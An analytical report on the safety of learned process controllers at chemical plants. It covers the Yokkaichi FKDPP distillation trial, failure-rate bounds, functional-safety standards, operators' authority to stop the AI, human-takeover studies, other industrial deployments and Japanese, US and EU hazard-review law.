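These bounds are the highest failure rates that fit reasonably well with a clean record, not estimates of how often the controller fails. A controller that failed dangerously once a year would still have a 91% chance of getting through the 35-day test without a failure, so the test is weak evidence about rare errors. The same controller would have only about a 2% chance of getting through four years, which makes the longer record much more informative.

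With the bound from the 840 hours, the first calculation gives 0.031 floods a year, or about one every 32 years. This stretches the formula, which assumes that the interlock rarely has to act. With the four-year bound, the result is 0.00075 floods a year. The safeguards matter a great deal because the controller's record alone can't establish a low accident rate.

According to Chemical Processing, the project needed at least 30 days of continuous AI control to count as a success, and the test ended when annual maintenance was due. This makes the statistics more reliable, because nobody stopped the test just when the results looked good. But the companies had to fit the test in before the shutdown, and they haven't said whether they also had a target failure rate.

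The four-year figure depends on several assumptions:

- **The model stayed the same.** It did not, and strictly the count restarts with each new model. A model with one clean year behind it has a bound of 3 failures a year.
- **The controller ran without interruption.** If it ran 95% of the time, four calendar years would contain about 3.8 years of running, and the bound would rise to 0.79.
- **Future conditions resemble past ones.** ISO/IEC calls the similarity between test data and real use a key assumption. Four years include only four winters and perhaps no example of a disturbance that occurs once in a decade.
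- **Someone would have recorded every dangerous failure.** Sakura reported no "model-related problems", but a bad command that an output limit blocked or an alarm caught might not have counted as one.

The companies could address the last point by publishing how often the limits blocked a command, how often the level alarms sounded and how often an interlock acted. Near misses are more common than accidents, so people could learn more from a few years of these counts than from the absence of an accident.

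No plant would wait 34 years to approve a controller. Engineers don't require such a long test of a PID loop because they can inspect its formula and draw on experience with thousands of similar loops. A learned controller could build up its hours in a simulator instead. At the speed JSR reported for training, a month of plant time in a day, 34 years would take one simulator about 410 days, or several simulators much less. ISO/IEC encourages simulator testing and suggests including rare, serious events more often than they really occur. The results would still apply only to the simulated column, so engineers would need evidence that the real one behaves the same way.

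### AI outside the safety function

The controller at Yokkaichi was not a safety device, but it could still affect how often the safety devices had to act. TR 5469 has a category for this. It sorts AI into four usage levels:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Works inside a safety-related system |
| B | Helps engineers develop a safety-related system |
| C | Has no safety function, but can indirectly affect one |
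| D | Has no safety function and cannot affect one, because of separation and control of its behaviour |

ISO/IEC's example for level C is an AI that raises or lowers the "demand rate" on a safety system, meaning how often that system has to act. The Yokkaichi controller fits because a bad pair of valve settings could raise the liquid high enough to trip an interlock. Keeping the AI on a separate computer would not be enough to reach level D, because its commands would still move the liquid. Engineers would also have to show that no combination of commands within the output limits could cause a trip.

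The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I and partly cover Class II, where engineers can fill the gaps with extra methods. For Class III, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set of methods in 2024. ISO/IEC expects deep-learning models to fall into Class II or III but does not classify kernel-based methods such as FKDPP. The class makes no difference at level D, where the existing standards are enough, but a Class III controller at level C would have no recognised route to approval.

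Level C also assumes that all learning happens before the AI goes into service. The Yokkaichi controller meets this condition if JSR's account of its training is right.

The ISO/IEC report supports the general approach at Yokkaichi, but it came out two years after the trial, so the companies could not have followed it. Because reinforcement learning is difficult to test, the report suggests, as one remedy, redesigning the system so that safety no longer depends on the AI, which in effect moves the AI to level C. Sakura's advice to "never depend on AI alone" amounts to the same thing.

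Even with the AI moved to level C, the demand rate still has to be addressed. IEC 61511 requires the specification for a safety instrumented system to state what might trigger it and how often. At Yokkaichi, any such figures for the column would originally have assumed that operators were moving the valves. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement lists "same safety as conventional systems" among the benefits of FKDPP, partly because the AI connects directly to the existing DCS. With the same interlocks, safety stays the same only if the AI doesn't trigger them more often than the operators did. It may well trigger them less often, since it reacts faster and doesn't get tired, but the companies haven't published trip counts from before or after the change.

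ISO and IEC are turning the report into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements for plants to use together with standards such as IEC 61511, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will give guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI. Both parts cover conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, so they should apply to plants like Yokkaichi. The examples in Part 3 were still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project listing, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. It isn't clear from the published scopes whether the specification will keep the four usage levels.

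## When could operators stop the AI, and on whose authority?

Operators at Yokkaichi could stop the AI themselves, in addition to the automatic protections. Both published accounts of this come from the vendor's side. Control Global reports in a sponsored article that operators could disable the AI and return to conventional control through the DCS. Plant staff told Yokogawa that if things went wrong they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation".

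Stopping the AI on this column most likely meant that an operator went back to adjusting the two valves by hand, because conventional control had already failed there. On most equipment, an ordinary control loop would take over instead.

Nobody used the stop during the 35-day test, although several operators phoned to ask whether they could. The plant paused the AI that spring to install a new model, so a planned stop has worked at least once. Stopping the AI during a disturbance is harder, and the companies have not described a case of it.

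### What a stop has to settle

Stopping the AI is a safeguard only if the operator knows when to do it and how the plant will respond. The people running the plant therefore need to answer at least five questions in advance.

| Question | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|
| Who may stop the AI without asking? | Operators could stop it; nothing on whether they needed permission |
| What should trigger a stop? | Nothing more specific than "if things go wrong" |
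| How long does the operator have? | Nothing |
| What position are the valves left in? | Nothing |
| How does control pass back without a jolt? | Only that it returns to the DCS |

The companies prepared a response plan for AI malfunctions before the switch-over, and it may answer all five, but they have not published it.

A written rule could tell operators to stop the AI whenever the liquid level has been outside its usual band of plus or minus 5% for 10 minutes. This would catch only mistakes that had already affected the level. Operators would need a different rule for a strange valve move at a steady level, which seems to be what worried those who telephoned.

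An operator may not have time to ask for permission before stopping the AI. In the invented column used earlier to illustrate output limits, the bottom has room for 15 tonnes of extra liquid, and a bad pair of settings adds 30 tonnes an hour. Suppose an alarm sounds after the first 5 tonnes, leaving 20 minutes before the remaining space fills. If the operator takes 6 minutes to recognise the problem and find its cause and 2 to stop the AI and enter new settings, and the level takes another 8 to stop rising, only 4 minutes are left, which is too short for a five-minute telephone call to ask for permission.

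Stopping the AI doesn't undo its last command, so the position of the valves matters. Many control systems hold a valve where it is when they lose their controller, which is sensible if the controller crashed while running well. But if the operator stopped it because its settings were bad, the valves would stay at those settings, and the invented column would keep gaining 30 tonnes an hour until someone entered new ones. Engineers could have the valves move to a preset position instead, but the right amount of heat depends on how much liquid is arriving.

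The last question matters most if the plant has a backup PID loop. While the AI is in charge, the loop may go on adding up the error even though its output goes nowhere. After a few hours it might call for a valve opening of 65% when the valve is actually at 40%. Handing over at that moment would throw the valve open by 25 percentage points. Engineers avoid this by resetting the loop's running sum at the handover:

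sum of *e* over time = (current valve opening − K₁ × *e* − K₃ × the rate at which *e* is changing) ÷ K₂

The loop's first command then equals the valve's current opening, and the loop adjusts the valve gradually from there, which engineers call bumpless transfer. When an operator takes over by hand, the DCS should likewise start from the valve's present position, not from the last number someone typed in, which could be months old.

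### The telephone calls

The evidence for the calls is a short recollection on Yokogawa's website. A member of the plant's production team remembered operators phoning several times during the test to ask "if it was OK to stop the AI". Some of its valve moves had surprised them, and they were "a little nervous at first". Yokogawa interviewed four staff members, including the team's manager and deputy manager, but doesn't say which of them took the calls. It also doesn't say when or exactly how often the operators called, what the column was doing, or what they were told.

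The calls are reassuring in one respect, because they show that the operators were watching closely enough to notice individual valve moves that they no longer had to approve. They also knew they could stop the AI and considered doing so. If the level was steady, a strange move was not an emergency, and it made sense to ask someone who knew the controller better. The product stayed within specification throughout, so leaving the AI running turned out well.

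But an operator who phones for permission on a calm night may also phone when the level is rising. The wording of the question suggests that the operators wanted permission, not just technical advice. They also had a reason to hesitate, because a stop in the third week could have left the test short of its 30-day target, with little time to restart before the maintenance shutdown. There is no evidence that anyone pressed them to keep the AI running, but they may well have known how a stop would affect the test.

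An unnecessary stop would have wasted some steam and required a few hours of manual work, whereas a late stop could in principle flood the column, so the sensible rule is to stop the AI first and telephone afterwards. The companies have not said whether they had such a rule. If they did, some of the operators either didn't know about it or weren't confident that it applied to them. The calls are good evidence that operators were paying attention in early 2022, but they also suggest that their authority to stop the AI was less clear than the companies' later descriptions imply.

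The calls may also have taught the operators that they didn't need to call, because each time the AI kept running and nothing went wrong. By the time of the interview, the operators felt comfortable leaving the valves to the AI, and a member of staff put its reliability at "100%". Experience justifies some of that confidence, but no controller is perfectly reliable, and someone who believes it is has little reason to question an odd command.

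Shinsuke Sakai, an engineering professor, describes a similar problem in the foreword to the journal issue edited by Mitomo and Shibasaki. When engineers began calculating stresses by computer, some treated the program as a black box and trusted it unconditionally. They missed errors that a simple hand calculation could have exposed, sometimes with serious consequences. For a column, the equivalent check is to compare roughly how much liquid is entering and leaving.

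Sakai also asks who should prevail when an AI and a person disagree in an emergency, and compares the choice to one in aircraft design. Sakai says Boeing gives pilots freedom to use their judgement, while Airbus relies on automation to prevent their mistakes. Sakai considers neither approach better, but thinks plants need to settle the question when they bring AI into safety work. On paper, the operator at Yokkaichi could overrule the AI, and the interlocks could overrule both. The telephone calls raise doubts about whether the operators felt able to overrule the AI.

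### How well people take over

Researchers have known for decades that people find it hard to supervise a machine that nearly always works. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of eye movements during supervisory work, summarises the usual difficulties operators may have in understanding what went wrong and choosing the right response when the automation fails.

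Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured the delay. They had 204 students run a simulated air traffic control sector and keep aircraft from passing too close together. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the student decided what to do. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by itself. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

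Students whose software normally acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts the software missed, but they did not overlook significantly more of them. This is roughly like comparing closed-loop control with advisory mode, although an advisory AI that proposes valve settings gives more help than software that only highlights a problem.

Students were more likely to catch a missed conflict after their trust in the software had risen, which simple over-reliance would not predict. An earlier study by the same team had found that rising trust made people slower. Workload had a clearer effect. The odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each one-point rise in a student's self-rated workload on a ten-point scale. A control room operator is most likely to need the stop during a wider plant upset, when workload is also highest.

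The experiment closest to a chemical plant is described in *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed the results of 87. Each participant dealt with three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to switch a nitrogen valve to manual and adjust it. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating.

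*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes four groups with different kinds of support. The best-equipped group had an AI adviser that detected faults early and listed the steps for recovery. The adviser combined a probability model with reinforcement learning, and it did not move any valves itself.

In the two easier faults, people with the adviser switched to manual sooner and recovered faster than a group with the same alarms and on-screen instructions but no AI. In the alarm flood, the adviser made no significant difference to how quickly they switched or how often they failed. The researchers used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood:

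| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper instructions | 22% | 31% |
| Alarms ranked by priority, paper instructions | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen instructions | 36% | 43% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen instructions and AI adviser | 31% | 45% |

The models differ on whether the AI group came first or third, so the table doesn't show whether the adviser helped. But they consistently predict that most people without ranked alarms would fail, and a direct comparison of the first two groups also showed significantly fewer failures with ranked alarms. Ranking a plant's alarms may therefore do more to help its operators take over successfully than adding another AI.

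How quickly operators switched to manual control did not help predict success in either model. The number of alarms and the type of fault were much better predictors. This suggests that stopping the AI is easier than knowing what to do with the valves afterwards.

### What carries over to the Yokkaichi column

A 12-second delay would hardly matter on a column like the invented one, where it would use 1% of the 20 minutes available. But the delay in a real control room could be much longer, because the operator has to work out what a slow process has been doing for the past hour.

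The students also had far more practice at noticing failures. Their software missed six conflicts in 90 minutes, while the companies at Yokkaichi reported no takeover in 840 hours. An operator there might work for years without seeing the AI make a serious mistake, which would make it harder to stay alert and to recognise a mistake when it comes.

By January 2022, however, the Yokkaichi operators had set both valves by hand for years and had just spent months entering the AI's proposals. They were probably better prepared to take over then than they will ever be again. They learned how the column responds by making some 35,000 adjustments a year between them, and the AI has since taken over nearly all of that work. A Yokogawa vice president told Hydrocarbon Processing that the column used to need manual intervention around the clock, and that with the AI "the operator did not need to do anything".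 This helps a busy control room, but it also removes the practice operators need for the manual fallback to work. Anyone hired since 2022 may have had very little of that practice.

Other industries have also faced the risk that automation erodes workers' skills. *Flight rules for clinical AI* describes how some younger airline pilots relied so heavily on autopilot that they lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand, and how the industry accepted only after decades of accident investigations that it had to invest in people as well as technology. Kansai Electric, one of the Japanese companies in METI's casebook, was automating inspection rounds at a power station. It feared a decline in technical skill because it still relied on veteran staff to respond to accidents. It began adding notes on the finer points of the work to its new manuals, alongside the procedures.

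Operators learn to balance two valves mainly by doing it, though notes help. The Yokkaichi plant already has a simulator of the column, which operators could use to practise taking over from a bad starting position. They could also run the real column by hand from time to time with little extra steam. If manual control uses 100 units of steam and the AI uses 60, and each of four crews runs the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, average steam use would rise to about 61.8 units, or 3%. The companies have not said whether operators do either.

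Staff at the plant, however, think they can learn new techniques by watching the AI. This is plausible for someone who already knows the column well enough to see why a move was clever, but it is a less reliable way to teach a beginner.

### Official guidance on human oversight

Government agencies have begun to address these problems, but only in general terms. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from the US and six other countries, published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. No Japanese agency took part. The guidance came out almost four years after the Yokkaichi trial, so the trial can be compared with it, but the companies cannot be faulted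 for not following it.

CISA doesn't rule out closed-loop control, but it advises companies to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Yokkaichi's controller arguably fits this advice, since it runs only two valves on one column.

The agencies also want companies to set thresholds at which a plant goes back to a system without AI, such as when the AI's performance drops below a safe level. They say every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and the plant's safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass the AI. Staff should keep up their manual skills and learn to check the AI's output against other sensors, or even their own senses. These checks would be particularly useful on a column where a faulty level transmitter had misled the controller.

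CISA is less clear about who may stop the AI. It advises buyers to agree with vendors on when AI features can be switched off, "with control given to the operator". But in most of the document, "operator" means the company that runs a plant, not the person on shift. A contract could follow this advice and still require a control room worker to get a manager's approval. The document does call for clear written procedures for interventions, which would be the natural place to say that no approval is necessary. It gives no response times and doesn't discuss what position the valves should be left in. Its detailed monitoring example is a maintenance system that can't control anything.

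In Japan, METI's casebook had already listed unclear operating methods and unclear responsibilities among the difficulties companies should expect when they put new technology into operation. It advises companies to revise their operating manuals as the work changes. It describes how companies dealt with worries about work quality and the extra burden on staff, but gives no example of a company that settled who was responsible for what.

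## What have operators elsewhere disclosed?

Outside Japan, at least four named companies have let a learned controller write to the control system of a running plant. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, uses Yokogawa's FKDPP algorithm at its Fadhili gas plant. The other three use controllers from Imubit, which sells AI to refineries. They are Big West Oil, which has a refinery in North Salt Lake, Utah; MOL Group, a Central European oil company; and Oxbow, which heats petroleum coke in a rotary kiln to purify it.

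Vendors helped produce all the accounts. Yokogawa (2025) announced the Fadhili project in a press release that quotes an Aramco executive, and Imubit's *Customers and results* describes MOL and Oxbow. The most informative source is *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond*, which Travis Legrande of Big West and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit wrote for the refining magazine PTQ (2025).

Imubit says it has deployed more than 100 closed-loop controllers, some of which have been in production for over seven years. If so, learned controllers were acting on industrial equipment around 2019, before the Yokkaichi trial. Yokogawa's claim to a world first may still hold, because Imubit's controllers usually give targets to the plant's existing control layers instead of moving the valves directly.

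| | Aramco, Fadhili | Big West Oil | MOL Group | Oxbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Acid gas removal unit | Catalytic cracker and two distillation columns | Catalytic cracker | Rotary kiln |
| What the AI moves | Not disclosed | Reactor temperature; heating and top temperature of the columns | Setpoints, not listed | Not disclosed |
| Hazard review and method | "Reliability and validity" evaluated; method not disclosed | "Site change management practices"; method not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
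| Limits on the output | Not disclosed, apart from the plant's existing safety functions | Constraints set by users; values not disclosed | Limits set by MOL's engineers; values not disclosed | An "envelope" set by engineers; values not disclosed |
| What operators can do | Not disclosed | Turn the AI off; set constraints and targets | Take over at any time | Take over at any time |
| When the model changes | Not disclosed | Team retrained one model for a new feed; checks not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
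| Public hazard analysis | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Reported result | Yokogawa: 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | PTQ: 2% more throughput in one column | Not disclosed | Imubit: 1–3% more yield, 15–30% less natural gas |

Vendors seem willing to say that limits exist and that operators can step in, but they don't publish the limits or an analysis of what could go wrong. We can't conclude much more than that from the table. Three of the four cases come from one vendor, Imubit, so the similar answers may partly reflect how it writes about its customers. The sample also favours successes, since a refinery that permanently switched off its controller would have little reason to help with an article about it.

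Big West may have detailed hazard reviews for each of its controllers, even though the magazine article about profit margins doesn't mention any. A HAZOP worksheet describes ways in which a refinery could catch fire, and few companies would want to publish that in such an article.

Imubit's *Process Safety Management and the Role of Industrial AI* covers hazard analysis and management of change. It suggests using AI to help with these reviews, for example by simulating a proposed change, but doesn't explain how a plant should review the AI itself.

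Imubit promotes closed-loop AI as "a protective layer against human error". But in a layer of protection analysis, the controller can't count as protection against an accident caused by its own bad setting, even though it may well make fewer mistakes than a tired operator.

### Big West Oil: running closer to the limits

Big West's refinery can process about 36,000 barrels of crude oil a day. Its first Imubit controller went on the debutaniser, a column that separates petrol from lighter material. The column was too small and often ran near or beyond its flood point. Each operator had a different way of keeping some distance from that point.

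The controller adjusts the heat at the bottom of the column and the temperature at the top together. Operators used to change one, wait a few hours and then change the other, according to Allison Buenemann, a marketing manager at Imubit. PTQ reports that the column ran noticeably better within a day or two. The company chose it partly because the staff could easily follow what the controller was doing. Senior operators checked the model's predictions while the team was building it, which is the closest the article comes to describing a technical safety review.

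PTQ also mentions "site change management practices", which could mean management of change, but elsewhere the article uses "change management" to mean persuading staff to accept new technology. With either meaning, the phrase is weak evidence of a hazard review because it appears in a passage about running several projects consistently.

The controllers make money partly by using up safety margins that operators used to leave. This isn't necessarily dangerous, because steadier control needs less margin, and the debutaniser may now flood less often despite its higher throughput. But a controller that runs right up to a limit loses some of the protection that a wider margin gives if the limit is slightly wrong.

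Diesel production at Big West shows how this works. Diesel has to meet a minimum flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite. Laboratory results arrived only three or four times a day, so the refinery aimed several degrees above the minimum. The second column's controller uses a continuous software estimate of the flash point, which allows a smaller buffer. Suppose the estimate's errors follow a bell curve:

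| Buffer above the minimum | Standard deviation of the error | Buffer ÷ standard deviation | Chance of falling below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 2 degrees | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 3 degrees | 2 degrees | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 3 degrees | 1.2 degrees | 2.5 | 0.6% |

The standard deviations are invented, but the buffers come from Buenemann, who says the refinery went from 5 degrees to 3. Doing that without extra risk would have required reducing the typical error by 40%. PTQ says the variability of the flash point fell significantly but gives no figure. It also describes a larger cut, of about 4–5°F from a buffer of 5–10°F. Perhaps the refinery narrowed the buffer again after Buenemann's account, although a cut that large would leave almost no buffer if it started at 5°F.

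### A cracker with a new feed

Big West's third documented controller works on the catalytic cracker, which uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. It continuously adjusts the temperature of the riser, the vertical pipe where most of the reaction happens. Buenemann reports that operators used to change this temperature about once a week.

That history matters because Imubit trains its controllers by reinforcement learning on a simulator of the unit, a neural network that learns from the plant's own records. PTQ says this training involves hundreds of thousands of simulations. PTQ also warns that the network can't learn how a setting affects the process if the setting hardly ever moved.

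With one change a week, five years of records would contain about 260 deliberate changes to the riser temperature. That might be enough to build a simulator from, especially if the actual temperature also varied between changes, but running the simulator a hundred thousand times adds no new plant data. Yokogawa and JSR avoided this problem at Yokkaichi by building their simulator from design data, although a design can also differ from the real plant.

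The controller initially raised the cracker's liquid yield by 0.6% on average, according to Buenemann. The improvement slowed after changes to the crude oil column altered the cracker's feed, and Imubit and Big West retrained the model on data from the new feed.

This is a real case of the unfamiliar feed in the invented HAZOP rows, and a fairly harmless one, with some lost yield reported. But Buenemann doesn't mention any warning from the controller that the feed had changed, and a fall in profit reveals such a change slowly. Neither account explains how the companies tested the retrained model, or whether operators tried its suggestions before it went back into closed loop.

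### Who can switch it off?

Operators at Big West appear to have clear authority to stop the AI. PTQ describes them as the people "who have the ability to turn off the technology", and Buenemann says they can turn it off if they don't trust its results. Neither mentions asking for permission, which had worried some operators at Yokkaichi.

Both accounts, however, treat the off switch mainly as a threat to the project's success. Big West aimed to keep the controllers on at least 85% of the time, and Buenemann says it comfortably exceeded this. That goal allows the controllers to be off for about 55 days a year, so an operator who stops the AI for a night hardly affects the score. The companies haven't published the reasons for these stops, which would be useful safety data.

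Big West also lets operators practice on an offline copy of the AI model. Its engineers enter scenarios such as a loss of cooling or a change in feed rate, and operators compete to bring the simulated unit back to a stable and profitable state. This could help preserve their manual skills, but the model was trained on plant records, so it may be least accurate in rare upsets, when practice would be most valuable.

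### How Imubit limits its controllers

Imubit's *AI Process Optimization for Refineries* gives the clearest public description of output limits, in a list of frequently asked questions. The controller normally writes a new target every 2 to 10 minutes. Imubit trains it to keep each target within set bounds, and separate logic in the software blocks any target outside them. The speed at which a target can move is also limited.

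If engineers let the AI vary the riser temperature over a 10-degree range, by at most half a degree every five minutes, it would need 100 minutes to cross the range, long enough for an attentive operator to notice. But two targets that are each acceptable can still be unacceptable in combination, as in the invented Yokkaichi example.

According to another Imubit page, operators can also adjust the controller's constraints and its limits on moves, within ranges that engineers choose. The person on shift can therefore tighten a limit when something looks wrong. A hazard review should assume the widest setting an operator could choose, not the one in use at the time.

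The blocking logic runs in the same application as the AI, so one fault could disable both. Imubit's page doesn't mention the SIL assessment or the attention to independence that the Japanese guideline calls for with such a limit. A customer could, however, add its own limit in the DCS.

Imubit's controller also disengages if it gets a "bad signal" from a "control critical" measurement, meaning one the model learned to use. The page doesn't define a bad signal, so it's unclear whether the term covers a transmitter that keeps reporting a believable level that is badly wrong, as one did at Texas City. That fault is harder to recognise than a dead transmitter.

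Switching off the AI is simpler when there is another controller underneath. If the AI was setting targets for ordinary control loops, those loops can presumably keep running on the last targets until an operator changes them. Oxbow may have less to fall back on, because it went straight from "no process control" on its kiln to closed-loop AI, according to Buenemann in *Keys to success with closed-loop AI in plant operations*.

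### Aramco's Fadhili gas plant

Raw natural gas often contains hydrogen sulfide, which is poisonous, and carbon dioxide. An acid gas removal unit washes out these acid gases with a solution of chemicals called amines. Steam then drives the gases out of the solution so the plant can reuse it. Too little amine, or amine that still holds a lot of acid gas, leaves hydrogen sulfide in the product.

At Fadhili, several FKDPP agents control this process together. Yokogawa says it trained them on a simulator, evaluated their "reliability and validity", and connected them to the plant's DCS "to leverage the safety functions of the existing plant". It introduced them in three phases, section by section, which was sensible because a bad agent in the first phase could disturb only part of the unit.

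Yokogawa doesn't say what the agents adjust, what limits their output or how an operator can stop them. The company's release also doesn't mention a period in which operators entered the AI's values by hand, a step Yokogawa described for Yokkaichi. Aramco may have included one.

Testing each agent separately could miss hazards that arise when several work together. For example, one agent might control the flow of amine while another controls the steam that cleans it. If the first slightly reduces the flow and the second reduces the steam, each change might be harmless alone, but together they leave less amine to clean the gas, and that amine is dirtier. Yokogawa describes its agents as "coordinated", so its engineers have presumably thought about this, but the release doesn't explain how the coordination works.

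The reported savings raise a similar question about margins. Suppose treating the gas takes 100 tonnes of amine solution an hour and operators used to circulate 120. If the 10–15% saving refers to circulation, the new flow would be between 102 and 108 tonnes. At 102 tonnes, a 2% rise in the amount of acid gas would use up the reserve. Perhaps the agents respond quickly enough to make a small reserve safe, or the unit had far more spare amine than in this example. Publishing the hydrogen sulfide readings from before and after the change would help settle the question.

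Aramco's contribution to the release is a statement by Khalid Y. Al Qahtani, a senior vice president, about efficiency, sustainability and shareholder value. He doesn't mention safety. The reported savings were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025.

Trade coverage provides little further evidence. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* repeats the safety passage from the release almost word for word. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the simulator tests covered how the agents behaved near their boundaries and that the plant's interlocks remained "fully intact". Both would be reassuring, but the article is unsigned and gives no source for either. It also says that the agents can adapt to scenarios outside their training, whereas Yokogawa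 says only that its AI can handle new situations "to a certain extent".

### Aramco's other project

Aramco's engineers have written in more detail about reinforcement learning for natural gas liquids, the heavier parts of natural gas, such as propane and butane, that a plant separates out. *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimization of Non-Linear Processes* (Bakhurji, 2024) describes an agent that chooses how pure two products should be and learns by running a detailed simulation several hundred times. When steam becomes more expensive, the agent recommends a less pure product, because the last bit of purity takes a lot of heat.

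The agent takes account of five prices and four constraints. The constraints all concern how much heating or cooling two columns can provide. They do not cover pressure or liquid level, so other parts of the control system must keep those safe. This is reasonable as long as the hazard review covers both the agent and those other parts.

It isn't clear whether this agent belongs in the table. Bakhurji says it can run "either as an advisory agent or an online agent", usually sending its targets through advanced process control, but doesn't say which arrangement Aramco used. Patel (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimization In Process Industry*, reports an "actual implementation" on a similar unit but doesn't specify the arrangement either. Bakhurji and Patel both say in their abstracts that reinforcement learning in industry needs to be safe and explainable, but neither abstract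 mentions a hazard review.

Bakhurji also wants to investigate training the agent further on live plant data after it goes into service. The agent would then be much harder to review than Big West's retrained model, which the team could compare with the old one.

### Where "autonomous" means something else

Some projects that sound autonomous don't belong with these four, because the AI only advised people. FKDPP, for example, has been used as an adviser as well as a controller. Control Global describes a trial at Craft Bank, a brewery in Kyoto Prefecture, where the algorithm planned the temperatures for fermenting a beer, and the brewmaster reviewed the plan and set them by hand. Craft Bank reports that fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336.

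Imubit's customer page lists four anonymous results, labelling two as coming from closed-loop controllers and two from models that staff consult when making decisions. The two advisory results are a 33% cut in furnace downtime at a refinery and a 0.5–1% gain in yield at a chemical manufacturer. The page gives no closed-loop result for a chemical plant.

An agreement to install a controller also doesn't show that it is running. Digital Refining's *Preem selects closed Loop AIO technology from Imubit* (2025) announced a partnership between Imubit and Preem, Sweden's largest fuel company. Imubit's page still lists an aim for Preem's catalytic cracker but no result.

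Chinese projects are harder to classify. GMT8 Press' *Sanning Chemical sulfuric acid production facility is connected to an AI brain* (2025) reports that a large AI model achieved "unmanned operation" of a unit in Hubei that makes a million tonnes of sulfuric acid a year. The supplier, a Chinese automation company called SUPCON, says in a release carried by AAP that its industrial model, unlike a standard language model, was built for time-series data such as sensor readings. "Unmanned" suggests that no operator was moving the valves, but either the AI or ordinary control loops with the AI advising could have been moving them. The GMT8 Press report doesn't specify which, so the table leaves Sanning out.

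Chinese plant engineers also use "autonomous" for systems that contain no learned controller, so a system described that way could realistically be ordinary automation. *Application of autonomous operation system in production of wet-process acetylene* (Bai, Zhang and Gao, 2024) describes an example at Shaanxi Beiyuan Chemical. The system combines better-tuned PID loops, advanced process control, guided operating procedures and alarm management. Staff can start or stop production with one button, and the aim is to run production with few or no people.

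According to OFweek, SUPCON plans to combine a distributed control system, safety instrumentation, alarm management and "intelligent" advanced process control at a coal conversion plant in Yulin. The combined system is meant to eventually make its own decisions. A hazard review would need to check that the control and safety equipment stay independent.

Hubei Xingrui, a chemical company, has installed SUPCON's system for autonomous plants. *Optimization of automatic control process in chlor-alkali production*, by Du and Wang (2024) of Hubei Xingrui, describes automatic dosing of sodium carbonate and automatic control of the level in a liquid chlorine tank. The paper's summary doesn't mention machine learning. The company may have added a learned controller since then, but automatic level control on a chlorine tank can reduce manual work without one.

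## Which hazard reviews does the law require, and who may see them?

In the United States, the European Union and Britain, a plant with enough hazardous material on site must review a change such as adding a learned controller before the controller operates a valve. Japanese law probably requires this too, though less clearly. But none of these laws requires a HAZOP for that particular change or makes the plant publish its analysis. The closest they come to requiring publication is the European safety report, which the public can request from larger sites.

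| | Japan | United States | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the plant review the controller first? | Probably, under workplace safety law; unclear under the gas law | Yes, through management of change | Yes, through the plant's safety management procedures |
| Must it tell a regulator first? | Only if the controller counts as a change needing permission | No | Only if the change could significantly affect major-accident hazards |
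| Who can see the results? | Workers, for the workplace assessment | Employees and their representatives | The regulator; the public can request a larger site's safety report, with parts removed |

### Japan: permission for equipment, trust for certified operators

The journal issue edited by Mitomo and Shibasaki lists four main safety laws for Japanese chemical plants, which cover high-pressure gas, fire, petroleum complexes and workplace safety. The gas law is the most relevant to a butadiene column. The *High Pressure Gas Safety Act* (1951), in Japanese Law Translation's tentative English version, requires a large producer to get the prefectural governor's permission to change its equipment or production method. For minor equipment changes, the producer only has to report to the governor afterwards.

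A learned controller may not need permission. The column makes the same product by the same distillation, so the method of production seems unchanged. The new computer and its link to the valves could count as equipment, but perhaps only as a minor change. A flowchart from Chiba Prefecture sorts changes mainly by hardware, such as towers, heat exchangers and pipes, and then by whether they need permission, a report or neither. A new model on an existing computer doesn't fit naturally into any of the hardware categories. Yokkaichi is in Mie Prefecture, which may handle such cases differently.

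If a plant does apply, the governor checks the change against METI's technical standards and considers the risk to public safety. The Act's articles on permission and changes don't mention control software or name a method such as HAZOP. The ministries' reliability guideline covers AI directly but isn't binding.

Workplace safety law probably fills part of this gap. Japanese employers must assess the risks of listed chemicals, including butadiene, when they change how people work with them, and must tell workers the results. Transferring control of two valves from operators to a program looks like such a change. But the employer chooses the method, and a short checklist might be enough.

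The gas law also requires large producers to write a "hazard prevention rule", which sets out how the site will stay safe. The producer files it with the governor, who can order changes. The rule is closer to an operating code than a HAZOP, but it could cover who may stop an AI.

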